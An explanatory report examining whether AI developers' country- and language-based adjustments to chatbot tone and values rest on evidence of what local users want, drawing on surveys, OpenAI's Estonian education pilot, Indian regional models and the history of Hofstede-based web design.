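# How accurate are developers' assumptions about what users in other regions want from AI?

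## What does a regional adjustment assume, and how can the assumption be tested?

A regional adjustment is a difference in an AI system's behaviour that depends on the user's country or language. A chatbot might write more formally in Japanese than in English, or, when asked about a family quarrel, give more weight to duty in one country and to personal choice in another. Developers plan some of these differences, while others arise unplanned from the training data. Both kinds imply an assumption about what people in a place want. That assumption may be based on tested preferences, or it may be a stereotype, meaning a belief about a group that someone applies to its members without evidence about them as individuals.

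Most of the systems in question are chatbots built on large language models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) describe two stages of training in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. Developers first train a model to predict text from a vast collection of documents, which produces a document generator with all the biases of that collection. They then turn the generator into an assistant, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Their recorded picks form a preference dataset, from which a second model learns to predict what people will pick. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers normally use one scoring model for everybody, so it averages over people who disagree.

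A regional adjustment undoes a little of that averaging. Developers can train the model on local data or, more cheaply, use the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first message. A country prompt, such as one line telling the model to answer for users in Brazil, can change every conversation in a deployment. The software industry calls this sort of work localization, which means adapting a product to a country or language. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) uses the word broadly, to cover local languages and accents, laws, and cultural norms and values.

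### Five kinds of adjustment

That breadth is a problem because the different things the word covers need different justifications. Language ability means understanding and writing a language such as Estonian. Local knowledge means knowing things like the Estonian school curriculum, which is part of what OpenAI is piloting with students there. Both have right answers, so a developer can check them with a test and doesn't need a preference survey to justify correct grammar or the right emergency number.

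If a country's law forbids certain content, the developer has to remove it or leave the market, however many users want it. A legally required adjustment is therefore not evidence of what local users want, and a preference study can't refute it. The developer can still tell users about the adjustment. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will mark legally required omissions in each response, with the type of information removed and the reason.

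The remaining adjustments are to tone and values, where the developer is guessing what users prefer. Tone covers formality, warmth, directness and humour. Values are what the system treats as right or sensible where people disagree. OpenAI says that localization may affect language or tone but cannot change the substance or balance of the facts presented. This distinction is clear in principle but can blur in conversation. For example, if a user asks whether to correct a colleague in front of others, a system instructed to be more indirect in that country could easily end up advising the user to keep quiet, when only the manner of its answer was meant to change.

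### Four claims in one assumption

"Users in country B want more formal answers" sounds like a single claim. It contains four, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. The average preference in B differs from the average elsewhere.
2. The gap is big enough to matter beside within-country variation, the extent to which people in B differ from each other.
3. The user's language or location picks out the people who have the preference.
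4. Those people want the system to act on it.

Most of the argument about culture and AI concerns country averages. The assumption that a developer can identify a user's region gets less attention, though it fails in obvious ways. For example, Arabic is the language of many countries, and people in those countries have different norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four language models with survey ratings of how appropriate people in 90 societies find everyday behaviour. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently. None of the four models reproduced this difference in English or Arabic, even though the prompt named the country.

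The last claim is the easiest to forget. People can share a taste and still not want a machine to presume it. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries whether there were any aspects of their culture that generative AI tools should never represent. More than 20 percent said yes; the figure was 28 percent in Brazil and 41 percent in Italy. Religion and tradition came up in every country. The question concerns depiction more than a chatbot's manners, and it is easy to say yes to "any aspects", so the figures don't transfer directly to formality or warmth. They do show that people can belong to a culture without wanting AI to perform it.

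Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's written answers about how an AI model should behave, and these offer weak evidence of the same. About 12 percent asked for some kind of customisation and about 1 percent rejected it. The customisation requests that the paper quotes are for adaptation to the task or the individual (one person wanted "Gen Z lingo"), and none are for adaptation to a country.

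### A worked example

Whether a gap between two countries' averages matters is partly a question of arithmetic. Suppose users in two countries of equal size rate how formal they want AI to be on a seven-point scale, and the average is 4.0 in country A and 4.6 in country B. In each country the preferences form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is roughly how far a typical user is from the national average.

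A survey of a thousand people per country would easily detect this gap, which is about nine times its standard error. But the gap is small compared with the differences among people in the same country, whose variance is 1.5², or 2.25. Each country's average lies 0.3 from the joint average of 4.3, which adds 0.3², or 0.09. Country therefore explains 0.09 of a total variance of 2.34, or about 4 percent. And 42 percent of B's users fall below 4.3, which puts them closer to A's average than to B's.

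In real data, this share varies widely with what researchers ask. *Personality traits across countries*, an analysis of about 130,000 people in 23 countries, found that country explained an average of 1.8 percent of the variation in 30 traits, and more than 5 percent only for liberalism. *Les Misérables*, a study of low wellbeing with 1.8 million survey responses, found that country accounted for about 24 percent of the variance when people judged their life as a whole and about 9 percent when they reported yesterday's stress and sadness. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman's meta-analysis of 558 studies put the figure at around 20 percent for cultural values, according to the abstract published by NC State. The example's 4 percent is thus plausible for personal style and probably too low for religion or politics.

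Suppose the developer has to choose one default level of formality for all of B's users. A common way to score the choice is the mean squared error, where a lower score is better. It is the average of the squared distances between the default and each user's preference.

| Default for B's users | Distance from B's average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, shared with A | 0.3 | 2.34 |
| 4.6, B's true average | 0 | 2.25 |
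| 5.2, an exaggerated local default | 0.6 | 2.61 |

The accurate local default is slightly better for B's users than the shared one. The exaggerated default adjusts in the right direction, since they want more formality on average, but it leaves them worse off than no adjustment.

A general rule follows. Write *t* for the true shift, from the shared default to B's average, and *s* for the shift that the developer assumes. Without an adjustment the mean squared error is the within-country variance plus *t*². With it, the error is the same variance plus (*t* − *s*)². The adjustment helps when (*t* − *s*)² is smaller than *t*², which reduces to *s*² < 2*ts*. So **an adjustment helps only if the assumed shift lies between zero and twice the true shift.** In the example *t* is 0.3, and any default for B between 4.3 and 4.9 is an improvement. The default of 5.2 assumes a shift of 0.9, three times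 the true one. (Counting plain distances in place of squared ones gives the same rule, as long as preferences spread evenly on both sides of the average.)

The within-country variance does not appear in the condition, so it doesn't affect whether the adjustment helps, but it does affect how noticeable the improvement is. Here, even a perfect default for B would reduce the error only from 2.34 to 2.25. The remaining error comes from differences among B's own users, and only information about individuals can reduce it. Letting users set the formality themselves could therefore reduce the error far more than knowing B's average exactly.

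A regional adjustment quickly loses its benefit when the system misidentifies where users are from. Suppose it gives the 4.6 default to everyone who writes in B's language, including some people who live in A and have A's tastes. Compared with the shared default, the average error falls by 0.09 for users from B but rises by 0.27 for users from A, from 2.34 to 2.61. Once a quarter of the recipients come from A, the adjustment has no net benefit, even though the developer knew B's average exactly.

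Under this rule, a developer who assumes half the true shift still gets three quarters of the possible gain. This matters because assumptions can understate differences as well as exaggerate them. All four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated the differences between societies at only 43 to 49 percent of their measured size. If the models at least had the directions right, an adjustment based on their estimates would be safe but weak.

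The models often got the directions wrong. For the average scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey's country averages was only 0.23 to 0.33. When a developer sets shifts for many countries at once, the rule becomes that the assumed spread, as a fraction of the true spread, must be less than twice the correlation between assumed and true shifts. GPT-5 barely passes, with a fraction of 0.49 against a limit of 0.54. Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly fails, with 0.47 against 0.46, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passes comfortably, with 0.47 against 0.66. These are rough calculations from figures averaged over 150 scenarios, and sampling noise in the survey lowers the correlations somewhat. Still, on these numbers, a developer who set everyday etiquette country by country from a model's own beliefs would do about as well as one who made no adjustment.

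### What each kind of evidence can show

To apply the rule, a developer needs to know the true shift. Researchers have five main ways to estimate it, which provide evidence about different parts of the assumption.

Opinion surveys are the most plentiful evidence. They can show that country averages differ and, if researchers also publish the spread, how the gap compares with the variation inside each country. They usually measure beliefs about life in general. Three frameworks of this kind appear often in work on AI and culture.

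*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the World Values Survey the most comprehensive repeated international survey of values. Researchers often use the survey's country averages as the human baseline when they evaluate a model.

The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions are two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from that survey. One runs from traditional values (religion and inherited belief) to secular-rational values (reason and social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

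The Hofstede dimensions score countries on traits such as individualism and power distance, which is the degree to which people accept unequal power. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that they are the most widely adopted framework in research on culture and human-computer interaction. Designers' reliance on them has drawn criticism, however.

Researchers produce scores like Hofstede's by averaging individual answers within each nation and then looking for patterns among the averages. *Cultures and Persons* stresses that the results do not represent individuals. Two attitudes may be correlated across nations but not among the people within them. Values surveys also can't show what a person with a given value wants from AI. A devout person, for example, may want a chatbot that shares the devotion or one that keeps out of it.

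Hypothetical scenarios come closer to testing the assumption, since the researcher can put AI into the question. Ge and colleagues asked Chinese, European American and African American respondents to imagine their ideal AI, and cautioned that such groups are not uniform. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers to an open question that also began with "Imagine", and found regional differences. Nordic respondents, for instance, were about 19 percentage points more likely to ask for customisation. But answers to such questions show what people have in mind at that moment, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, who had no prior hypotheses, warn that the differences might vanish under direct questioning.

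Preference datasets record choices between responses. A person sees two to four answers and picks one, so the choice is a reaction to actual answers. It doesn't show why the person preferred that answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they wanted one that wasn't offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about a loss. If every answer offers secular comfort, nobody can choose a religious one, and the dataset will wrongly suggest that nobody wants one. When the researchers offered people answers with contrasting values, they found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries they studied.

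Even when people choose freely, they may not choose what they prefer. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* reports that Japanese participants chose in line with their own preferences less often than Americans did, but that subtle social cues brought their choices closer to their preferences. Users' choices can also conflict with what they say they want. Truthfulness was the most common demand in the written instructions, made by 49 percent of respondents. Yet in a sample of 50 conversations from the same project, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most errors. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

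A live experiment randomly gives some users the adjusted system and others the unadjusted one, then compares the outcomes. It is the only design that can test all four claims together, provided that the experimenters assign the adjustment by language or location, as the product would. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), for example, people in several countries talked with a chatbot rather than just imagining one. The design's weak point is the outcome measure, since longer conversations may mean that users are content or that they are having trouble getting an answer.

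Usage logs record what people do when no researcher is asking. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Logs are good evidence of topics and habits but poor evidence of unmet wishes, because people adapt their requests to the product they have. If few users in a country ask for emotional support, they may not want it from a machine, or they may have tried it once and found it clumsy.

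### How the numbers mislead

If a survey reports a gap of 0.6 on a seven-point scale, the whole gap could be an artefact, because people in different countries use rating scales differently regardless of the question. Some favour the ends of the scale, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with any statement, a habit that *Clusters of cultures* describes as more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) shows that such habits can hide a real difference or create a false one. If people in one country reserve the high numbers for strong feelings, their average can match that of a country where feelings are milder. A gap can also appear between two countries that feel the same if people in one of them prefer extreme answers.

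They then re-examined a published finding from 45 countries that self-reported experiences of love rise with economic development and fall again at the highest levels of development. Once they adjusted for respondents' tendency to choose extreme answers, the curve flattened so much that the data no longer supported it.

Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, tested ways to prevent the problem with 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 MBA students in 16 countries. Going from a five-point to a seven-point scale cut the share of middle answers from 21.2 to 13.2 percent, though part of the drop is expected because the middle makes up less of a longer scale, and the two scales went to different groups of students. Countries also differed less in how much people used the middle and the ends of the scale, but the tendency to agree hardly changed. Asking people to rank their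 top three solutions to a concrete problem worked better than ratings, because it leaves no scale for people in different countries to use differently. Choosing between two chatbot answers has the same advantage, which is a good reason to trust a choice over a rating when the two give different results for a country.

Translation also introduces errors. Harzing and colleagues cite an experiment in which people assigned numbers to the words of a rating scale. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" scored 87, while the Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. A Japanese respondent who ticks the word for "good" is thus giving higher praise than an English speaker who ticks "very good". Giving everyone the questionnaire in English doesn't solve this, because earlier work by Harzing found that countries look more alike when people answer in English than in their own language, perhaps because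 people hedge in a foreign language or adapt to the culture they associate with it.

Some of the best data on AI may therefore show gaps between countries that are smaller than the real ones. The 1,500 people in the open-ended study were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and van Liemt and colleagues ran their survey in English in India and Nigeria.

Samples recruited online tend to be younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the national population, and the size of this bias can differ between countries. van Liemt and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but in their demographic breakdown every Nigerian respondent is under 35 and more than half of the Americans are under 25, while the French and German samples include people over 75. They weighted the answers to match each population, but weighting can't add the views of Nigerians aged 35 or over,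 because none took part. Differences between the Nigerian and German answers may therefore partly reflect age.

The last distortion comes from the question people are asked. When asked what is appropriate, people report the rule, which may differ from what they want. A developer who mistakes the rule for a preference will build a system that is more or less conventional than its users. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States scenarios in which a local custom conflicted with a personal preference, such as waiting for the host before eating when one would rather start while the food is hot. Participants said what they would do themselves and what others would consider socially appropriate.

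In Brazil and India, people were more willing to depart from custom themselves than they thought proper. In the United States and South Africa, they were less willing to do so than they thought proper. The gaps were modest on the whole, but they went in different directions, so no single correction can convert answers about norms into answers about wishes. The study also found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country, and that outsiders agreed more about a country's customs than its residents did. Borah and colleagues connect this with the tendency to see strangers through simpler schemas. If that explanation is right, developers' agreement about what users in a distant country expect is little evidence that they are correct.

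## What evidence do developers give for their regional adjustments?

In February 2026 OpenAI said it adapts ChatGPT to individual countries because governments ask for it. According to OpenAI, these governments want "sovereign AI", a loose term for systems that a country helps build and control, and don't consider translation enough. The statement includes no user surveys, experiments or usage figures to show what people in any country prefer.

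Much of the statement concerns what localization may not change. Those limits require less evidence about users than changes do, because a developer can promise not to alter facts without knowing what Brazilian users prefer.

### What OpenAI allows to vary

The limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company's models should behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the root rules at the top. OpenAI's system-level rules rank next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines, which a model may set aside because of context, even if nobody has told it to. In the October 2025 version, localization may never override anything above the guideline level, except where the law requires it.

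In its March 2026 post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI classes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which change only on an explicit instruction and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". It classes tone and style as guidelines, which it designed to adjust to cues.

The hierarchy therefore limits changes to facts much more than changes to tone. If a model becomes more deferential when a message is in Japanese, the rules permit it, even if nobody at OpenAI ever decided that Japanese users want deference. Users may not find out about the change. OpenAI promises to mark legally required omissions, as well as information that it adds. It also promises to be open about "significant" adaptations, but a shift in formality may well not count as significant.

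OpenAI's promises on disclosure and on the balance of facts also apply only to products that it offers directly to consumers. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies that build on its models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. A ministry that runs a chatbot for its schools could fall into either group.

### The Estonian pilot

Estonia's pilot is the only one that OpenAI's statement names. It belongs to AI Leap, a national programme to bring AI into upper secondary schools. When Estonia announced the programme in 2025, its education minister, Kristina Kallas, said that the country's competitiveness depends on preparing young people for AI (Euronews, 2025). Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, summarised Wall Street Journal reporting on a second motive: students were already using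 chatbots for homework, and officials thought a ban impractical, so they decided to change the teaching.

Officials also set conditions for suppliers. Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, told The Innovator that the ministry had negotiated with the French company Mistral, but that its product couldn't yet offer what the ministry wanted. OpenAI and Google had to agree not to train their models on student data and to keep the data in agreed data centres. Apolitical reports that the app must also be able to recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the student to Estonian support services.

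OpenAI describes the localized ChatGPT as incorporating Estonian curricula and teaching approaches. The most visible change is that it asks questions, which Fàbregas Gomis (2026), in *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes*, presents as part of a strategy to encourage good use of AI in class. This is a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't rest on any theory about the Estonian character. Officials chose a teaching method that they could also have chosen in Portugal. The pilot therefore can't show whether OpenAI correctly guesses the tone or values that people in a country want.

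OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Responsible AI in Education*, gives some evidence of what users think of the student app, ITI. According to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, the app got an average satisfaction rating of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5. A net promoter score, which can range from −100 to 100, is the percentage of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not recommend it or would do so only weakly. The unenthusiastic therefore clearly outnumbered the enthusiastic. The ratings came from 182 people, and the summary doesn't specify whether they were all students. The app is intended for about 20,000 users.

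These ratings don't show that localization failed, because no comparison group used the ordinary ChatGPT, and a tutor that answers a question with another question may annoy students while teaching them more. OpenAI warns in the report that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and it advises governments to insist on independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. Satisfaction is still relevant as evidence of what users want, and here it was lukewarm.

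Of 828 teachers who answered a survey after the programme's first year, 794 had used AI in their work. Of those, 723 estimated how much time it saved them, and the average was 1.8 hours a week. The programme gave teachers premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and their tasks differ from students' tasks, so comparing the two groups' figures doesn't test the localized app against a general one.

A smaller inquiry suggests that experience can vary widely even within one small country. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in Estonia's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht, draws on visits to five upper secondary schools between February and April and interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers about their use of AI and their trust in it. The differences between schools surprised the author most. At some, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. A low rating from such a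 school may have little to do with how the chatbot talks.

The University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI and AI Leap to study how AI affects learning among more than 20,000 students. OpenAI (2026) has committed to publishing the findings, but the November report did not yet include any learning results. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics has separately analysed the programme's risks, including those to what AI Leap calls the values of Estonian education. Both projects are useful, but neither is a study of what users prefer.

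OpenAI also reports survey results from other countries in its education programme. In Kazakhstan, nine in ten of the educators surveyed said ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, was useful for work. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity, with savings of around five hours a week. These results support giving educators a chatbot, but they would support localizing it only if other educators had tried an unadapted version and liked it less.

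### A survey that led to one global default

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries how its models should behave. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A model wrote three of the four answers to represent different opinions about the ideal response. Participants also explained their rankings, in their native language if they wished.

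The researchers then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI made some changes to the Spec in response but did not ask the participants whether the new wording matched what they meant.

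This is much better evidence than a government's request, but OpenAI used it to revise a single set of defaults for everyone. It acknowledged that some disagreements reflect cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone" and left them to future research, which might produce several sets of defaults.

The sample would in any case have been too small to set the regional adjustments country by country. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which left around 670 people across the other 18 countries, or an average of 37 per country. With 37 people in each of two countries, the difference in the worked example above, 0.6 points on a seven-point scale of formality, would be only 1.7 times its standard error, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Participants also had to read English, which probably made the national groups more alike than the populations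 they came from.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released the participants' reasons in *CoVal* as criteria for a good answer. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted relevant Islamic context. Both groups could reasonably claim to be respecting local culture, so a developer who resolves to be "culturally sensitive" about Senegal still has to choose between them.

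Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, including 297 new participants. When two answers scored differently, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They caution that the data can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond. The data would provide even weaker support for claims about people in a particular country.

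*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a process for gathering the public's views and using them to train a language model. A developer could in principle run this process separately in each country and compare the results before deciding whether any regional adjustment is needed.

### Characters for India, advice about formality

Meta's chatbot characters are a more direct attempt to suit local taste. In September 2025 Business Insider reported on job descriptions for at least four roles developing characters for markets such as India, Indonesia and Mexico. According to a repost of its article, *Meta is paying contractors up to $55 an hour* (2025), the contractors would be based in the United States and "work with locals". They had to be fluent in Hindi, Indonesian, Spanish or Portuguese. The characters were for Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp,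 according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Recruiting US Employees To Build AI Chatbots In Hindi* (2025).

Meta, which saw these countries as important for growth, started the initiative. The job descriptions show that Meta hired for fluency and that the people it hired would live outside these countries. Someone who grew up in Delhi and now lives in California may know India very well, but a team working abroad could still assume it was right because its members agreed, a danger that Borah and colleagues' findings suggest. The job descriptions don't show what the characters were like, how much influence the local collaborators had, or whether Meta tested the characters on users.

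The language model developer Cohere has argued more openly than OpenAI for adjusting tone. *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a Cohere paper, lists calibrating formality and directness to the user's cultural context among the features of a culturally aware system. Cohere does cite users. It recruited 81 volunteers through social media and research contacts, and some of them complained about tone. One German participant wrote that AI "messes up formality". That is good evidence of a fault in AI's German, where a writer has to choose between a formal and an informal word for "you", but it doesn't establish how formal Germans, let alone people in the other countries, want a chatbot to be.

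### Unpublished evidence and absent evidence

Any of these companies may know more than it has published, so the lack of a published study doesn't prove that a developer is guessing. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users by May 2026 and could easily have compared two levels of formality in a dozen countries. It also says its work on the Model Spec incorporates what its teams hear from people around the world.

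In some cases, though, the public record shows a gap in the research. OpenAI says its survey project left cultural divides for later, so the project didn't establish what people in any one country want. A report published in November 2026, well after the localized app had reached students, still didn't include the Estonian learning results. For Meta's characters, the job descriptions don't show whether there was a gap, because they would look the same whether Meta had done careful research or none.

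A regional adjustment helps only if the shift a company assumes is between zero and twice the true shift. Private evidence may convince the company that its assumption is in that range, but users, regulators and researchers have no way to check.

### Do local builders know their users better?

One could reasonably argue that companies in California are the wrong people to guess what users in other regions want, because a team in Bengaluru should know what Indians want without a survey. Many countries are now building their own regional or sovereign models.

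*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested models built with this approach, comparing six made for Indian users with six global ones. The Indian models and five of the global ones had between 7 and 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The sixth global model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues examined the models' values and their knowledge of everyday practices, using India and the United States as points of comparison.

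The test of values began with the ten World Values Survey questions that place a country on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. When the models were asked in English without any mention of India, the average American's answers were closer to the average Indian's than any Indian model's were. Telling the models to answer as an average person in India brought the global models' answers closer to the average Indian's by about 20 percent on average, but the Indian models' answers by only 6 percent.

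They then used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they measured the similarity between two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated how far a model leaned towards either country:

*tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)*

A model that reproduced the Indian answers exactly would score 1, and one that reproduced the American answers would score −1. No model leaned towards India by a statistically significant amount. Sarvam-M, the largest of the Indian models, scored about −0.22 and leaned further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the French model its developers built it from.

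One of the questions shows why such a score should be interpreted with care. When pollsters asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53 percent of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, and 17 percent said it would be very bad, compared with 63 percent of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98 percent of its probability on "very bad", so it was far more one-sided than the Americans it supposedly resembled. It also isn't obvious that a chatbot that favoured military rule would serve Indians better. Under OpenAI's policy, a localized ChatGPT couldn't shift the balance of facts on such a question anyway.

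The knowledge tests avoid this problem, since a model for India ought to know Indian customs whatever its users' politics. Agarwal and colleagues asked every model 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States. For four of the Indian models, they could compare the score with that of the underlying global model.

| Indian model | Built on | Correct on India: global → Indian model | Correct on the US: global → Indian model |
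|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta's score on India improved. The small differences mean little, because with 46 questions a change of two or three points amounts to about one question, even if a model answers each question many times. Some of the larger losses may reflect worse instruction-following rather than less knowledge of India. Agarwal and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong, so a model that had become worse at following the multiple-choice instructions would appear to know less. Gajendra's loss of about ten points on both countries fits this explanation.

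In 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette, such as whether a guest may pass the salt with only the left hand, Mistral 3.1 was right 61 percent of the time and Sarvam-M 35 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. On American etiquette, Sarvam-M did slightly better than Mistral. This makes its low Indian score harder to explain away, because if Sarvam-M had simply become worse at taking tests, its scores on both Indian and American etiquette should have fallen.

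Finally, 115 Indian participants each wrote four short texts: essays on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or the regional model, Sarvam-M. Texts written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to the unaided ones (average similarity 0.575, against 0.559 for GPT-4o). Agarwal and colleagues describe this advantage as small (a standardised difference of 0.28). For foods and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It also suggested a barbecue to a participant who had chosen India's Independence Day as a favourite festival.

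An instruction that the user was Indian made all of the first suggestions Indian, but they used phrases like "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". A developer who checked only whether the foods were Indian would have called this a success. But the researchers measured resemblance to Indian writing and did not report which suggestions the participants liked. Someone who asks for help with an essay may want it to sound different from their own writing.

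These results refute the idea that building a model locally is enough. Local builders may still know their users better, since most of their knowledge probably never reached the models. Agarwal and colleagues found from the technical reports that almost every Indian model relied on training examples translated from English, or on far too little local data to offset the Western text its base model had learned from. An American's request for advice still reflects American concerns after it is translated into Hindi. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion, so replacing the foreign base model may not be enough either.

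The comparison covers one country and models that were small even by 2025 standards. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the models as prototypes for larger ones, such as those the Indian company Sarvam is building. Larger models trained on more Indian writing might do much better. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes another obstacle, which is that explicit cultural material becomes much scarcer in the later stages of training. An earlier study that it cites calls this a "cultural data funnel". If so, adding local text early in training could help less than adding local people's judgements at the end, when a model learns which answers its users prefer.

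### Governments as stand-ins for users

Governments have some good reasons to ask for localization. An education ministry is responsible for the curriculum and for protecting students' data, and nobody expects it to let students decide whether an AI maths tutor should give them the answers. Greece's rules for AI in secondary schools, as Park summarises them, require trained teachers to supervise its use and forbid the profiling of students and teachers. The government's authority is enough reason for OpenAI to comply with decisions like these without studying users' preferences.

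Having that authority doesn't mean a government knows how an adult in Tallinn wants a chatbot to respond to a question about divorce. On such matters, a government's request is evidence of what officials want. Officials may be right about the public, but they also have interests that users don't share, including national prestige, bargaining power with foreign suppliers, and sometimes control over what people read.

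Governments also differ in how well they represent their people. The first partners in OpenAI's education programme include Estonia, where voters can remove a government whose school policy they dislike, and the United Arab Emirates, where no election decides who governs. A developer that treats a government's requests as evidence of what local users want is therefore making a less plausible assumption in the UAE than in Estonia. The developer could test this assumption by asking users directly, without the ministry choosing who answers.

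## What does the history of localized software, assistants and robots show?

Designers were guessing what foreign users wanted long before chatbots, and researchers later checked some of those guesses with the users themselves. The results give a first idea of how far developers can trust a plausible assumption about a country.

### Websites designed from country scores

In 2000 the designer Aaron Marcus and Emilie Gould proposed using Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions to design websites. Hofstede had originally scored countries on these dimensions using surveys of IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. One dimension, uncertainty avoidance, measures how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity. In the Dr. Dobb's article *Are You Cultured?*, written with Gould's help, Marcus advised designers to limit choices and content for countries that score high, and to give users in low-scoring countries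 more options and more freedom to explore.

The article's evidence consisted of existing websites. Belgium scores 94 for uncertainty avoidance, and the Belgian airline Sabena had a simple home page. The United Kingdom scores 35, and British Airways offered more than twice as many choices. This comparison shows what the two airlines' designers built, but passengers may have disliked both sites. The article also links the crisp, functional layout of Siemens's Pakistani site to Pakistan's score of zero for long-term orientation. But it attributes the layout to the influence of Siemens's German headquarters as well, and a layout chosen by headquarters would not be evidence of Pakistani taste.

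More systematic comparisons gave mixed results. *Does culture matter on the web?* (Burgmann, Kitchen and Williams, 2006) examined banking and education sites in Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom. Some differences between the sites fitted Hofstede's cultural dimensions, but some similarities contradicted them. *A Visible Language Analysis of User-Interface Design Components and Culture Dimensions* (Marcus and Baumgartner) called it "an open question" whether Hofstede's findings explain the differences between corporate websites.

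Marcus did eventually ask users, in *User Validation of Cultural Dimensions of a Website Design* (Marcus and Alexander, 2007), for which 25 people from 11 countries tried a financial website and returned a questionnaire. There were about two people per country, and all lived near San Francisco. The paper still draws conclusions about whole nations, such as that Italians need a design particular to their country. It also contrasts the German participants with Chinese people, who supposedly enjoy images in place of text, although nobody from China took part. The British participants, like the French and Mexican ones, wanted less white space, even though France and Mexico score high on uncertainty avoidance and the United Kingdom scores low.

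The study's most useful result, largely separate from the scores, was that most participants objected to the site's pictures of a golfer or a baseball player, which made it look like a site for Americans. A company can fix this by changing the picture, without needing a theory of national character.

Few researchers could have corrected the design advice. According to figures that Ge and colleagues cite, only 28 of 3,286 papers in leading human-computer interaction publications from 1990 to 2006 focused on culture.

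### From countries to individuals

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney has long objected to how people use Hofstede's scores. *Fashion founded on a flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) focuses on the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is also true of its members. A hung jury, for instance, is indecisive as a group because its members are decisive and disagree.

The fallacy can reverse a conclusion as well as exaggerate it. McSweeney's main example comes from W. S. Robinson, who in 1950 compared illiteracy with foreign birth in the United States. Among individuals the correlation was slightly positive (0.12), so immigrants were a little more likely to be illiterate. Among states it was strongly negative (−0.53), because immigrants had tended to settle where most people could read. A website designer could make the same mistake. Even if sites have fewer links in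 countries that accept hierarchy, the people there who accept it most may not want fewer links.

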